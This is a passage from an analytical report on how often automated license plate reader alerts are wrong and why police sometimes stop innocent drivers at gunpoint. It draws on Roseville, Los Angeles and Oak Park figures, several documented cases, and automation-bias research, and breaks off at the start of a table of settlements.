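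Departments can already choose which NCIC categories reach their officers, so they could narrow their alerts without new cameras or a court ruling. Fewer alerts would make it easier to check each one. Norfolk's cameras detected more than a million vehicles in March 2026. EFF and the ACLU report that less than 1% matched a hot list, but that could still mean thousands of alerts in a month. Narrower categories would also stop alerts over minor matters. In DeKalb County, Georgia, police wrongly pulled a driver over twice after Flock cameras flagged her new car for supposed insurance violations.

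The harm would fall mainly on people whose cars are stolen. If Mourtgos and Adams are right that cameras speed up recoveries without adding to them, many owners might only wait longer to get their cars back. Thieves might also be bolder if they knew that police no longer sent a patrol car when a camera read a stolen plate. Existing studies do not separate the deterrent effect of alerts from that of stored images.

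The remaining false alerts could be more dangerous. Officers who believe they are following a kidnapper or an armed suspect have stronger grounds to draw their guns than officers looking for a stolen car, and courts are more likely to accept that decision. Innocent drivers would be less likely to be stopped, but the stops might be more frightening. Police would therefore still have to check the plate and call the agency that entered it whenever the emergency left time.

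## How often alerts are wrong

Published figures for how often alerts are wrong range from fewer than one in a million to more than two in three. Much of the gap arises because people count different things and then quote a figure for one as if it measured another.

### Four rates that people confuse

Vendors often publish the share of passing vehicles whose plates the camera captures, and the share of characters the software then reads correctly. Flock puts these at more than 98% and more than 96%, according to *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an article by Red Banyan, a public relations firm that advises technology companies. Neither figure shows how often police receive a false alert. To find that out, someone has to check how many of the flagged cars police were really looking for. The share of stops that are justified is a different figure, because officers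 ignore many alerts and catch some of the false ones.

| Rate | Counted out of | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Plates captured | Vehicles that pass the camera | Speed, darkness, obstructions |
| Characters read correctly | Characters on captured plates | Blur, dirt, similar-looking characters |
| Correct alerts (alert precision) | Alerts sent to police | Misreads, record errors, a shortage of wanted cars |
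| Justified stops | Stops that follow an alert | False alerts that nobody catches |

Here, a stop is justified if police had a valid reason to be looking for the car. A court may find an unjustified stop lawful if the officers reasonably relied on an inaccurate record.

Joel Feder's case shows how far apart these rates can be. The camera captured the plate on his Range Rover, and Langley told him in The Drive that the alert "wasn't even a misread." The sighting led police to surround him, but it would presumably count as a success in Flock's accuracy figures.

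### A hypothetical town

Even a very accurate plate reader can send mostly false alerts when wanted cars are rare. In an invented example, a town's cameras read ten million plates in a year, and 200 of them belong to wanted cars. The software reads 99% of plates perfectly, and the town has no filter for doubtful reads.

The software will read about 198 of the 200 wanted plates correctly and send a true alert for each. It will also misread about 100,000 of the other plates. Suppose that one in 200 of these misreads matches a hot-list entry, which adds 500 false alerts. The town's police then receive 698 alerts in the year, and 72% of them are false, even though the software sends a false alert for only one plate in every 20,000.

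| The hypothetical town | True alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 198 | 500 | 72% |
| The software reads 99.9% of plates perfectly | 200 | 50 | 20% |
| Ten times as many wanted cars | 1,980 | 500 | 20% |
| Perfect software, but a quarter of the 200 records are out of date | 150 | 50 | 25% |

Making the software ten times more accurate reduces the share of false alerts as much as having ten times as many wanted cars would. A police department in a town with little car theft should therefore expect a larger share of its alerts to be false than a department using the same cameras in a city with a lot of car theft. The last row shows that when a quarter of the records are wrong, at least 25% of alerts will be false no matter how well the cameras read plates.

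The example also applies to the proposal to limit live alerts to the most serious cases. If the town removed half the entries from its hot list at random, it would receive about half as many alerts, both false and true. Officers would have fewer to check, but the share would stay at 72%.

The real proportions vary from place to place. In Maryland, about 0.2% of reads matched any list, and an ACLU analysis cited by Red Banyan found that most of those matches concerned registration or emissions. Cars wanted for serious crimes were rarer still. Misreads are more dangerous than random errors because software tends to confuse similar characters. When it turns an 8 into a B or a 1 into a 4, the result often looks like a real plate number and may belong to another car.

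### Roseville's 1,011 misreads

The Roseville Police Department has published the clearest count of misreads. Flock's software misread the plate in 1,011 of the department's 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024, or 71%. At most 29% of the alerts were correct, since some of the other 416 may have relied on outdated records.

The headline of Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* presents 29% as the share of plates the cameras read correctly, but the article itself accurately describes the figure as a share of alerts. Roseville has not said how many plates its cameras read in those two years, so nobody can work out from its count how often they misread an ordinary plate.

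The 1,011 misreads also involved fewer than 1,011 drivers, because the software misread at least one car's plate repeatedly. Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* quotes at length a Business Insider report based on hundreds of pages of the department's records. In the summer of 2024, a Sacramento officer said that Flock had sent six false alerts about one car because the software kept reading a 9 on its plate as an 8. The owner said he would remove his plate cover, but soon afterwards there was another false alert. A dispatch supervisor wrote that the staff had memorised the plate, which protected the owner in Roseville, but an officer elsewhere would not have recognised it.

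Flock calls Roseville an unusual customer. The city asked for cameras that photograph only the backs of vehicles, to avoid recording faces. Flock says the city also used older hardware and placed the cameras higher and farther from traffic than the company normally recommends. In 2024 Flock gave the department an analysis that attributed the misreads to blurry images of distant vehicles, trees and plate frames that hid parts of plates, and software that confused N with V and 1 with 4. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* reports that a Flock product manager told the department he was "writing code as we speak" to improve the system.

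Distance and old hardware probably explain a good part of the problem. Photographing only the backs of cars is a weaker excuse, since many states issue no front plate and cameras there also rely on rear plates. Flock also says that Roseville's cameras have improved significantly, but the police department disputes this. In April 2025 a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates it had flagged the previous week were wrong, according to Red Banyan. One bad week proves little about a trend, but it suggests the cameras had not improved significantly by then.

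The city also rejected a suggestion from Flock that officers ask drivers to remove plate frames that made an E look like an F. The city still uses the cameras and says they have helped solve crimes.

These misreads are hard to reconcile with the confidence filter that Langley described. He was speaking in 2026 about how the system works "today," so Flock may have raised its threshold since Roseville's count. But the car with the 9 on its plate suggests that the software can misread a 9 as an 8 with enough confidence to pass any threshold. A stricter threshold would also make Roseville's cameras miss more wanted vehicles, and they were already missing some.

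Police were reporting similar problems before Flock existed. TheBlaze's *License plate readers in this city track 263430 cars* (2014) reported that three plate readers in Menlo Park, California, scanned 263,430 cars and produced 141 hits, the "vast majority" of which a police staff report described as false reads. Only one hit led officers to a stolen vehicle. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Letter to Berkeley City Council* (2023) cited an earlier randomised trial in Vallejo to argue that inaccurate reads were "surprisingly common." These results show that the problem in Roseville is not limited to one vendor, but they came from older equipment and don't show how well today's cameras read plates.

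### What Flock's percentages mean

Jalopnik points out that Flock has at various times claimed accuracy of anywhere from 93% to 99%. The two figures may describe the same camera, since 99% accuracy per character gives about 93% accuracy for a whole seven-character plate if errors are independent. The 93% figure does seem to refer to whole plates, because Flock said in litigation that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates.

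Flock's published figure of more than 96% for characters is harder to fit in. At exactly 96%, with independent errors, the software would read only about 75% of plates perfectly. It also has to identify the state, which Flock says it does more than 97% of the time, and that would bring the share down to about 73%. (Red Banyan includes missed plates as well and arrives at 71%, which matches Roseville's misread share only by coincidence.)

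The 96% and 93% figures could both be right if the errors were concentrated on a few plates. One hundred seven-character plates have 700 characters, so a 4% error rate means 28 wrong characters. If 93 plates are perfect, the other seven must average four errors each. That could happen if most errors came from plates that were badly blurred or half hidden, but it doesn't fit single-character mistakes, such as reading a 9 as an 8, which were common in Roseville. Flock may also be understating its character accuracy, because "more than 96%" could mean 98%. The company has not published its test method or sample, and says only that the figures apply in optimal conditions. In its policy for the readers, on the Flock Safety website, it promises a "high rate of accuracy" but gives no number.

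An independent test would help settle this. In 2021 the research firm IPVM tested Flock's readers and found that they got the state wrong in about one read in ten. Such mistakes matter because two states can issue the same plate number, as happened with the Aurora family and Shauna Ashmon. IPVM says Flock later blocked it from buying the cameras. A Flock spokesperson told a newspaper that IPVM had tested in an indoor lab. The spokesperson then withdrew that claim but maintained that a controlled test at a single point in time could not reflect real road conditions. IPVM replied that it varies the light, angle, speed and weather. Its result is five years old, and the software has probably improved since, but Flock's objection is a reason to allow more tests in more places.

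### A billion errors a month

The Institute for Justice applied the 93% figure to the 20 billion plates that Flock says it reads each month and inferred "well over one billion inaccurate readings." The calculation gives 1.4 billion, but some of the missing 7% may be plates that the cameras never captured rather than misread. If Flock's cameras capture 98% of plates, about five of every seven failures are misreads, or about a billion a month.

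Other Flock figures give very different totals. Feder took the 99% on the company's website as the share of successful reads and got 200 million errors. Flock's figure of 96% accuracy per character implies about five billion misreads if errors in different characters are independent. The Institute's estimate is a reasonable rough count of misreads, but the true number could be several times higher or lower.

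The error rate is much less useful for judging how often wrongful stops happen. Most misreads match nothing on a hot list and never reach an officer, though they could mislead a detective who later searches the stored images. When Feder put his own total to Langley, Langley told The Drive that the figure to worry about was the rate of false positives, which the error rate does not measure. He is right, and Flock is better placed than anyone to collect that rate from its customers and publish it.

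Langley instead gave his figure of fewer than one questioned alert in a million. But Flock's website puts the rate at nine in a million, according to *Clocking Flock*, an article in the security industry magazine *Security Management*, which could not verify the figure.

Roseville's count shows that neither figure reveals much about accuracy. Flock would have to send about 112 million alerts to expect 1,011 false ones at nine in a million, and more than a billion at Langley's rate. Flock may well send that many over a few years, but then Roseville alone would account for every false alert expected nationwide. A more likely explanation is that officers seldom report false alerts to Flock. They see that the plate is wrong and drive on, or they don't notice. In Plymouth, nobody questioned the alert before the stop.

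### How Los Angeles became "one in three"

The most widely quoted error rate is based on figures from the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, although the office did not calculate the rate itself. The office reviewed August and September 2025, when the LAPD's cameras read 210,568,103 plates. During those two months, Axon cameras inside about 1,500 patrol cars sent officers about 50,180 alerts on 5,911 different plates. A plate could set off several alerts at once, because every police car that arrived at a scene might read it.

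Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles after these alerts. Another 68 stops led to 74 arrests. In 161 cases the plate matched the hot list, but investigation showed that the car was not stolen.

Futurism, which Slashdot also quotes, added the 161 false alerts to the 337 recoveries and divided 161 by the total of 498. It described the result, 32.3%, as a "one-in-three chance at pulling an innocent person over." Other denominators give very different answers:

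| 161 false alerts as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| False alerts and recoveries (498) | 32% |
| False alerts, recoveries and stops that led to arrests (566) | 28% |
| All plates that set off an in-car alert (5,911) | 2.7% |
| All in-car alerts (about 50,180) | 0.3% |

The two higher figures are closer to alert precision because they include only alerts that officers followed to a result. The lower ones treat all other alerts as correct, including 4,575 for which officers recorded no action. In many of those cases, nobody may have found out whether the car was still stolen. The 28% figure is slightly better than Futurism's because it also counts arrests as results, provided that the inspector general did not count the same stops among the recoveries.

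Even so, 28% is only a rough estimate. The inspector general warned that the data were not "a complete or accurate measure" of what officers did, and found that they had recorded the wrong outcome for 1,182 alerts. The 161 cases also exclude misreads, so the full share of false alerts could be higher.

None of these figures measures how likely an innocent person is to be pulled over. The inspector general reported 161 alerts for cars that were not stolen but did not say how many ended in a stop. Officers may have cleared some of the cars with a computer check or found them parked. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* described all 161 as stops, though elsewhere it used the looser word "investigated." A Los Angeles Council District 13 post kept closer to the evidence, referring to at least 161 alerts for vehicles that were not stolen. Officers used high-risk tactics in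 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, but the review gives no such figure for the 161 cars that were not stolen.

Some coverage also blamed the wrong company. The Record's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety* reported that Flock had wrongly identified the 161 vehicles as stolen. All 161 cases came from Axon's in-car cameras, not Flock's cameras on poles. The Axon cameras had read the plates correctly, so better cameras would not have helped. The LAPD said such cases generally happen because other agencies or owners are slow to clear a record. That probably explains most of the 161, but the inspector general mentioned delays only as an example and did not give a cause for each case.

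Roseville counted misreads but did not report outdated records, while the Los Angeles figure covers only cars whose plates the camera had read correctly. If 28% of Roseville's 416 correct matches had also been for cars police were no longer looking for, only about one alert in five would have been right. Nobody knows whether Roseville's records were that bad, but a department can't show how often its alerts are wrong by publishing only one kind of error.

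### Fifteen stops in Oak Park

Oak Park, Illinois, the Chicago suburb that ended its Flock contract in 2025, counted stops as well as alerts. Its police department reported every stop to a citizens' oversight committee each month, according to *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR) in the Village* by the police chief (Johnson, 2025). *May 2024 Flock Analysis*, by the committee's chair (Barnhart, 2024), totals those reports for August 2022 to April 2024.

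Eight cameras scanned more than five million plates in those 21 months, and police made 37 stops. Thirty-two were for cars reported stolen. In 15 of those, the state's police database was wrong and the car should not have set off an alert. That is 47% of the stolen-car stops and 41% of all stops.

The same 15 mistaken stops amount to no more than three for every million plates scanned, so a vendor could truthfully say that more than 99.999% of scans did not lead to a mistaken stop. A critic could say that nearly half of the stolen-car stops were mistaken, which is the relevant figure for a driver being pulled over.

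Barnhart's committee had a reason to stress the errors because it wanted the village to cancel the contract, but the numbers came from the police, who had no reason to overstate the errors. The small sample is a bigger weakness. If the 32 stops were a random sample of such stops, the long-run share of mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 64%, and even 31% would be a serious problem.

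The committee also found that every driver and passenger in the 15 mistaken stops was Black, except in one case where the person's race was unknown. Black drivers accounted for 76% of all 37 stops. Fifteen cases are too few to show why this happened, but the harm from bad records fell unevenly on people driving through Oak Park.

Later figures differ because the police had almost stopped acting on alerts. They reported no stops in the first four months of 2024, although the cameras sent 140 alerts about stolen cars in April. In the second half of that year they made two stops, over an armed robbery and an attempted murder, which together led to four arrests and the recovery of two guns, according to Wednesday Journal (2025). Neither stop appears to have been a mistake. The Institute for Justice's statement that a third or more of Oak Park's alert-based stops went wrong in a "typical" reporting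 period refers to the earlier months, when police made more stops.

In 2025 the committee found "no evidence whatsoever" that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any Oak Park investigation. It had repeatedly asked the police for the results of their searches and had not received them. This supports the committee's complaint about secrecy, but it does not show that the searches were useless. The two stops in late 2024 also suggest that the alerts had some value.

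### The Institute for Justice's list

No national agency counts wrongful stops that follow an alert. CBS News verified more than a dozen. The Institute for Justice built on that work and a list from the Electronic Frontier Foundation by searching news reports and court records. By July 2026 it had found at least 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023. In nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases, officers realised their mistake only after pointing guns at someone.

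The Institute later added more cases, and its online list now has 36 incidents. One is Roseville's set of 1,427 alerts, which led to no wrongful stop that the department knows of. Several others did not begin with a live alert, such as the San Diego case in which police searched for a red Alfa Romeo and jailed a passenger from the wrong one. The list is therefore best read as cases in which plate-reader evidence was bad or police misused it. It covers only fixed cameras, so it excludes Denise Green, whose plate a patrol car's camera misread, and would exclude any stop that followed one of the 161 in-car alerts in Los Angeles.

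The Institute attributes a third of its original cases to machine errors, but that share may be too high because its list labels some record errors as misreads, including both Range Rover stops. A list of 27 cases also cannot show how common each cause is nationally. Flock's share of the cases does not show how accurate its cameras are compared with other vendors', because Flock, as the largest vendor, would have the most cases even if its cameras were no worse.

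The Institute says its total is probably an undercount, "perhaps by a significant margin." Oak Park's figures suggest this is an understatement. Police there recorded 15 mistaken stops in 21 months with eight cameras. That is more than half as many as the Institute found nationwide over about eight years, and none of the 15 is on its list.

Oak Park's rate comes to about one mistaken stop per camera per year. That isn't a safe estimate for the whole country, since other departments may have better records or make fewer stops. The mapping project DeFlock estimates that Flock has more than 100,000 cameras, according to Security Management. Even at a hundredth of Oak Park's rate, police would make about a thousand mistaken stops a year.

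Most mistaken stops would never reach a journalist or a court. A driver who gets an apology after five minutes has little to sue over and may never learn that a camera was involved. Barnhart noted that most of the drivers stopped in Oak Park lived elsewhere and probably did not know how to complain. His committee had received no specific complaint about any of the 15 mistaken stops.

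## Whether officers catch the error before they draw their guns

In four well-documented cases between 2020 and 2026, officers recognised that an alert was wrong only after pointing guns at the people in the car, although the evidence was on the car, in the record or available by phone. These stops are harder to excuse than ones where nobody at the scene could have known about the error. The cases cannot show how often the human check fails, because a stop that an officer avoids by reading the plate doesn't make the news. They do show when officers skip the check, and experiments on how people use advice help explain why.

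### Aurora: the right number on the wrong vehicle

In the summer of 2020, Brittney Gilliam was sitting in a parked Dodge SUV outside a closed nail salon in Aurora, Colorado, searching her phone for another one. Her six-year-old daughter, her sister and two nieces were with her. The police department's system had flagged the Dodge to officers as stolen (Slevin, 2024, *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police*, Associated Press). The stolen vehicle was actually a motorcycle in Montana with the same plate number.

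Officers walked up with their guns drawn. The SUV had tinted windows, so they did not know there were children inside until they had ordered everyone out. One officer, who had graduated from the police academy two days earlier, asked colleagues who arrived later whether she should handcuff all the girls, and one told her to handcuff some. Officers kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes. They took off the girls' handcuffs after about eight and a half minutes, when they realised the car was not stolen.

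The characters on the plate matched, so the officers needed to compare the state and the type of vehicle, both of which were in plain view on the parked car. The Institute for Justice lists the case as a misread, but Slevin's account is the better source because it relies on the prosecutors' investigation.

The prosecutors found no evidence that the officers had committed a crime, partly because the officers had followed their training for a high-risk stop. They also called the incident "unacceptable and preventable." Both findings can be true because an officer can carry out every step of a high-risk stop correctly without asking whether the car is stolen. The department suspended one of the two officers for 160 hours.

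### Toledo: an officer who read out the plate

According to Brandon Upchurch's complaint in federal court, police rules in Toledo, Ohio, require officers to compare the license plate with the alert by eye. On April 11, 2024, Officer Adrian Wilson was looking for a stolen tan Chevrolet Malibu after a Flock alert when he stopped Upchurch, who was driving a red Dodge pickup.

The complaint quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *‘Get the… Off Me!’* alleges that Wilson took cover behind his car door, pointed his gun and ordered Upchurch to throw out his keys without comparing the plates. He then radioed for backup and read out the truck's actual plate number, and the complaint argues that from then on he knew the alert was wrong. It quotes his explanation that he continued because Upchurch's behavior made him believe "there was something more to the situation."

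When other officers arrived, Wilson told them that Upchurch was not complying but did not mention the plate. They aimed their guns at the truck while Wilson fetched his police dog. Upchurch was filming on his phone and demanding to know why they had stopped him. By his account, he was about to kneel on the grass when Wilson set the dog on him, and it bit him.

In the description of their video, *Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024*, police say that Upchurch did not fully comply with orders and that the plate pictured on the truck was registered to a Malibu. The second claim cannot be right if the two plates differed. The department later gave Wilson a verbal reprimand for "failing to verify the plate as stolen," which supports the central allegation. All three criminal charges against Upchurch, including one that Wilson added three months after the stop, were dismissed. Upchurch has since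 agreed to settle his lawsuit, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘What Is All You Doing, Man?’*.

Reports differ on the stolen plate's number. Atlanta Black Star gives the truck's plate as JLL 7637 and the stolen one as JLL 7362, which would mean the camera got three of the four digits wrong. The Institute for Justice says the camera misread a 7 as a 2, which would make the stolen plate JLL 7632. The news site probably swapped two digits. In both versions, the truck's plate ended in 7 and the stolen one in 2.

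Wilson may not have seen the different make and colour as a warning, since thieves swap plates. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found that in two months officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles, and 24 stolen plates from vehicles that nobody had reported stolen. But a mismatch is evidence of a crime only if the plate on the car is the stolen one, so it makes reading the plate more important.

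Upchurch's behaviour is also poor evidence against him. An innocent driver held at gunpoint without explanation is likely to argue or hesitate. If officers may treat that reaction as a new reason for suspicion, they can justify continuing almost any mistaken stop.

### Sherwood: one letter off

On February 11, 2026, a dispatcher told officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, that the plate on a black Tahoe belonged to a vehicle stolen in Little Rock. The officers stopped the Tahoe with guns drawn and handcuffed a man and a woman. The couple's six-week-old baby sat alone in the back, according to the Institute for Justice.

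The Tahoe's plate ended in X, but the stolen plate ended in Y. BroBible's *Arkansas Cops Order Family Out Of SUV At Gunpoint* reports that an officer discovered the difference after radioing the plate to dispatch. Focal News describes body-camera video in which an officer told the woman, "Your plate is not stolen. It's one letter off."

The officers could see the plate before the stop and could have read it to dispatch in seconds. They may have thought someone had already checked, because the warning came from a person. But a dispatcher who had only the alert's number could confirm no more than San Francisco's dispatcher did in Denise Green's case.

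One officer told the couple that he would not call the cameras "completely perfect." He seems to have known that they make mistakes, but this did not change how the stop began.

### Brookfield: a car fresh from the evidence lot

Police in Milwaukee first stopped Amber Newell on July 27, 2026, at gunpoint, with a 12-year-old and a baby in the car. They kept the car for about a week and a half while forensic investigators examined it.

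CBS 58's *'Constant issue'* reported that the vehicle had no connection to the homicide Milwaukee police were investigating. Milwaukee police inspector James Hutchinson later said in FOX6 News' *Milwaukee police defend Flock cameras amid misuse investigations* that the car was used in the killing, and that someone Newell had lent it to was there but she was not. He was in a better position to know. If he is right, police had a good reason to look for the car in July but no longer had one by August 6, when they returned it to her.

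Nobody removed the alert. Newell drove out of the tow lot that afternoon with her boyfriend and within minutes passed a Flock camera. Police in neighbouring Brookfield received the alert at 4.46 p.m., according to a statement by their chief, Garcia (2026). The alert linked the car to a homicide and to a suspect police believed had a gun. Officers surrounded the car on Interstate 94, drew their weapons and handcuffed the couple.

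The camera had read the plate correctly and the record was still active, so checking the plate or running it again would not have exposed the error. Other evidence could have exposed it. Milwaukee's entry described a Buick Enclave, but the dispatch record, which the broadcaster InvestigateTV obtained and Focal News summarises, noted that the plate belonged to a silver Chevrolet Traverse. The two models look alike, so the mismatch may have been another mistake in the entry. The car also carried a sticker from Milwaukee's evidence lot, and Newell told officers that she had just collected the car and had the papers.

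It is unclear whether anyone noticed the wrong make before the officers drew their guns. They probably saw the sticker and heard Newell's explanation only afterwards. Even then, one officer said, "We've just gotta go by what it says." The couple sat handcuffed in a patrol car until Milwaukee police called back to say they no longer wanted the car or the plate.

Garcia defended the stop the next day, writing that his officers "did not stop the 'wrong' vehicle," that they had enough objective facts to act on, and that their conduct met the legal standards of reasonable suspicion and probable cause. His defense has considerable merit, because the officers thought they were following an armed killer on a motorway, and a current police record supported that belief. Even Newell's lawyer, B'Ivory LaMarr, said he understood Brookfield's actions and blamed Milwaukee, according to CBS 58's *Driver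 speaks after she was arrested twice when vehicle was mistakenly flagged*. Milwaukee police admitted that their staff had failed to remove the alert.

Newell thinks officers had time to check. "Somebody should have called and verified," she told InvestigateTV. A dispatcher could have called Milwaukee as soon as the alert arrived, while officers were still looking for the car. The body-camera video also weakens Garcia's defence. His officers called uncleared alerts "a constant issue," and when one said Milwaukee had released the car without clearing the record, another replied, "Why does that not surprise me?" If Brookfield's police often receive outdated alerts from Milwaukee, they have a good reason to call Milwaukee before surrounding a car. Garcia's argument may still succeed in court, because a stop can be lawful even when a better procedure would have prevented it.

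Newell was still at risk after the phone call. According to a note in the dispatch record, it might be "a while" before the car was cleared from Flock. Later that month, twelve members of Milwaukee's city council asked their police chief to have a person verify an alert before it contributes to a high-risk stop.

The drivers in Sherwood and Brookfield were freed by a check that officers should have made first. It took minutes in both cities and required no new equipment.

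### Automation bias

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, can make people overlook a problem that the machine has not flagged, or follow a wrong instruction when they have better information in front of them. A false alert can lead officers to make the second kind of error.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students in a simulated flight task. All of them had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

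Professional training offers only partial protection against trusting a wrong automated suggestion. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
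|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists made the wrong call more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong. A number plate is far easier to read than a mammogram, so an officer who looks at one carefully should do much better. But the radiologists had to look at every image, while officers in Toledo and Sherwood could start a stop without comparing the plates.

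Other researchers have found that people do not defer to computers any more than to human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and were not detectably more likely to follow it when it came from the algorithm. This does not mean that they judged the advice well.

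That result fits the stops better than the idea that officers simply trust machines. Officers in Sherwood acted on what a dispatcher told them, and the backup officers in Toledo acted on what Wilson told them. Having a person pass on the alert doesn't help a department unless that person compares the photograph with the record, and it may even make the alert more convincing.

It is hard to call Brookfield's officers victims of automation bias, since they were openly scornful of the records. They seem to have doubted the system in general but felt bound to act on this alert, because ignoring a correct alert about an armed killer could get an officer killed. Teaching officers that alerts are often wrong might help those who believe them too readily, but officers who already know this need a rule that allows or requires them to wait for an answer.

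Roseville's staff were checking alerts in which misreads were common, but people tend to be worse at catching errors when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures similar to X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An officer who sees a misread once in several years is also looking for something rare. More accurate cameras would still reduce wrongful stops unless checking got worse faster than the cameras got better.

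### What officers hear before they arrive

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested how wrong information affects officers' decisions to shoot. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020), he put 306 serving officers through a firearms simulator. They answered a call about a suspicious man, who then quickly pulled an object from his pocket. Taylor randomly varied what the dispatcher told them about the man.

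When the object was a phone, 28% of officers who had been told nothing about it shot him. The share was 62% among officers who had been told by the dispatcher that he seemed to be holding a gun, and 6% among those who had been told he was holding a phone.

The experiment is limited as evidence about plate readers. The officers had a fraction of a second and could not check what they had heard, while an officer following a car often has minutes. The false message was also about a gun, while most alerts are about stolen cars. The closest real case is Newell's, in which officers believed that the suspect was armed. She told FOX6 News (*Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*) that she had wanted to phone her mother but feared that a sudden movement would "end my life."

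Taylor's 6% is as important as his 62%, because accurate information before the encounter prevented most of the mistaken shootings that would otherwise have happened. The same effect could protect drivers. If the message to the officers in Aurora had identified the stolen vehicle as a motorcycle, they might never have approached the SUV with guns drawn.

A stolen-car alert also leads many officers to expect a weapon, because they assume that car thieves are armed. The charges from the 68 Los Angeles stops that ended in arrest, 46 of them high-risk, give some idea of how often that is true. The inspector general lists 49 arrests for stealing or taking a vehicle, three for possessing a firearm as a convicted felon, and an unspecified few for robbery or assault with a deadly weapon.

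The list appears to give only one charge per arrest, so some of the suspected car thieves may also have had guns. Even so, it offers little support for the Plymouth chief's view that the driver of a stolen car will statistically be armed. There is better reason to worry that the driver will flee, since nine alerts led to pursuits. All of these figures come from people police arrested, not from innocent drivers.

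### Traffic, missing reasons and too many alerts

Officers have difficulty checking alerts. A fixed camera reports where a car was moments earlier, so the officer has to find it, often in traffic or in the dark. A plate reader on a patrol car may flag a vehicle going the other way. The Los Angeles inspector general notes that officers sometimes cannot turn round safely, are busy with another incident, or are outside the car and don't hear the alert.

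These difficulties explain missed alerts better than they explain wrongful stops, because an officer who can't get behind a car can't stop it either. Gilliam's car was parked, as was Joel Feder's in Plymouth, and Green's was at a red light. A high-risk stop also usually requires several police cars, and the first officer can read the plate to dispatch while waiting for them. Wilson began his stop in Toledo before his backup came. Speed was a serious obstacle only in Brookfield, where the missing check was a phone call that someone at a desk could have made.

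An alert also may not show why police want the car. In Los Angeles, officers have to look up the reason on the patrol car's computer, and they decide whether to use high-risk tactics partly based on what they find. An officer in a hurry may therefore decide whether to draw a gun before knowing whether the entry concerns a violent suspect, a stolen car or a missing person. Los Angeles requires officers only to "attempt to verify" records before an investigative stop. Officers who want to search plate data must take a two-hour course and pass a quiz, but the department does not require refresher training.

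The number of alerts also makes it hard to check each one. Police in Oakland, California, reported more than a million alerts in 2025, or nearly two every minute. If a dispatcher spent three minutes checking each one, the work would take 50,000 hours a year, or about 28 full-time jobs. A city with a tight police budget would struggle to pay for that.

But an alert only needs checking if an officer is going to act on it, so the number of checks should depend on how many cars police intend to stop, which is far smaller than the number of alerts. The total may also include the same car many times. In Los Angeles, each flagged plate set off more than eight alerts on average. Even a large citywide total can leave each officer with a manageable number. The 50,180 in-car alerts in Los Angeles work out at about one for each equipped car every two days.

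A large number of alerts could still do harm, because officers may learn to ignore nearly all of them. Officers who do this will tend to respond to the alerts that sound most serious, such as those about a homicide. If those alerts are wrong, they are also the most likely to lead officers to draw their guns.

### The race of the people stopped

Gilliam, Upchurch, Newell, Denise Green and Anthony Sims are all Black. It is reasonable to ask whether mistaken stops fall more heavily on Black drivers, but publicised cases cannot show whether they do, partly because some outlets look specifically for cases with Black victims. The Institute for Justice's list does not give the drivers' race.

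Oak Park's count is better evidence because it covers every stop that police reported. In at least 14 of the 15 mistaken stops, everyone stopped was Black. Comparing that count with the village's population, about a fifth of which is Black, is misleading because most of the drivers stopped lived outside Oak Park, which borders Austin, a mostly Black neighbourhood of Chicago.

A fairer comparison is with the other drivers whom police stopped after an alert. About 28 of the 37 stops involved Black drivers. If the 15 mistaken stops had been spread at random among the 37, at least 14 of them would have involved Black drivers only about once in 25 times. So Black drivers probably did bear more than their share of the mistakes, even among people police had chosen to stop. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one suburb.

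The cause is even less certain. The cameras read plates, not faces, so Atlanta Black Star's comparison with facial recognition, which has performed much worse on Black women, does not apply. Possible causes include camera placement and outdated records. When police recover a stolen car but leave it on the list, the person at risk is often the owner. If car theft is more common in Black neighbourhoods, owners there will face more false alerts even if every officer treats drivers equally.

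Officers may also be more willing to believe an alert about a Black driver. In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people were more likely to follow advice when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find this effect among civil servants in their third experiment, which took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, or the earlier result may not hold for professionals.

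Race could affect both whether officers act on a false alert and how they treat people afterwards. Slevin reports that a state civil rights investigation found a deeply ingrained culture of racially biased policing in Aurora's department. That makes it more plausible that officers would have treated a white family differently, but the finding concerns the whole department and cannot prove what happened in that car park. To test this, researchers would need the race of every driver police stopped after an alert, right or wrong, and a record of whether officers drew their guns. The Los Angeles review did not break down its stops by race.

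## Who has paid, and whether paying changed anything

Drivers who win money after a mistaken stop nearly always get it from the city or county whose officers stopped them. In the cases that became public, the companies that send alerts and the agencies that keep bad records have paid little or nothing. The car rental company Hertz paid the largest sum, over false theft reports.

These are the best-documented settlements with local governments. All but Seattle's involved a plate reader.

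| Who paid | Settled | What went wrong | Sum |
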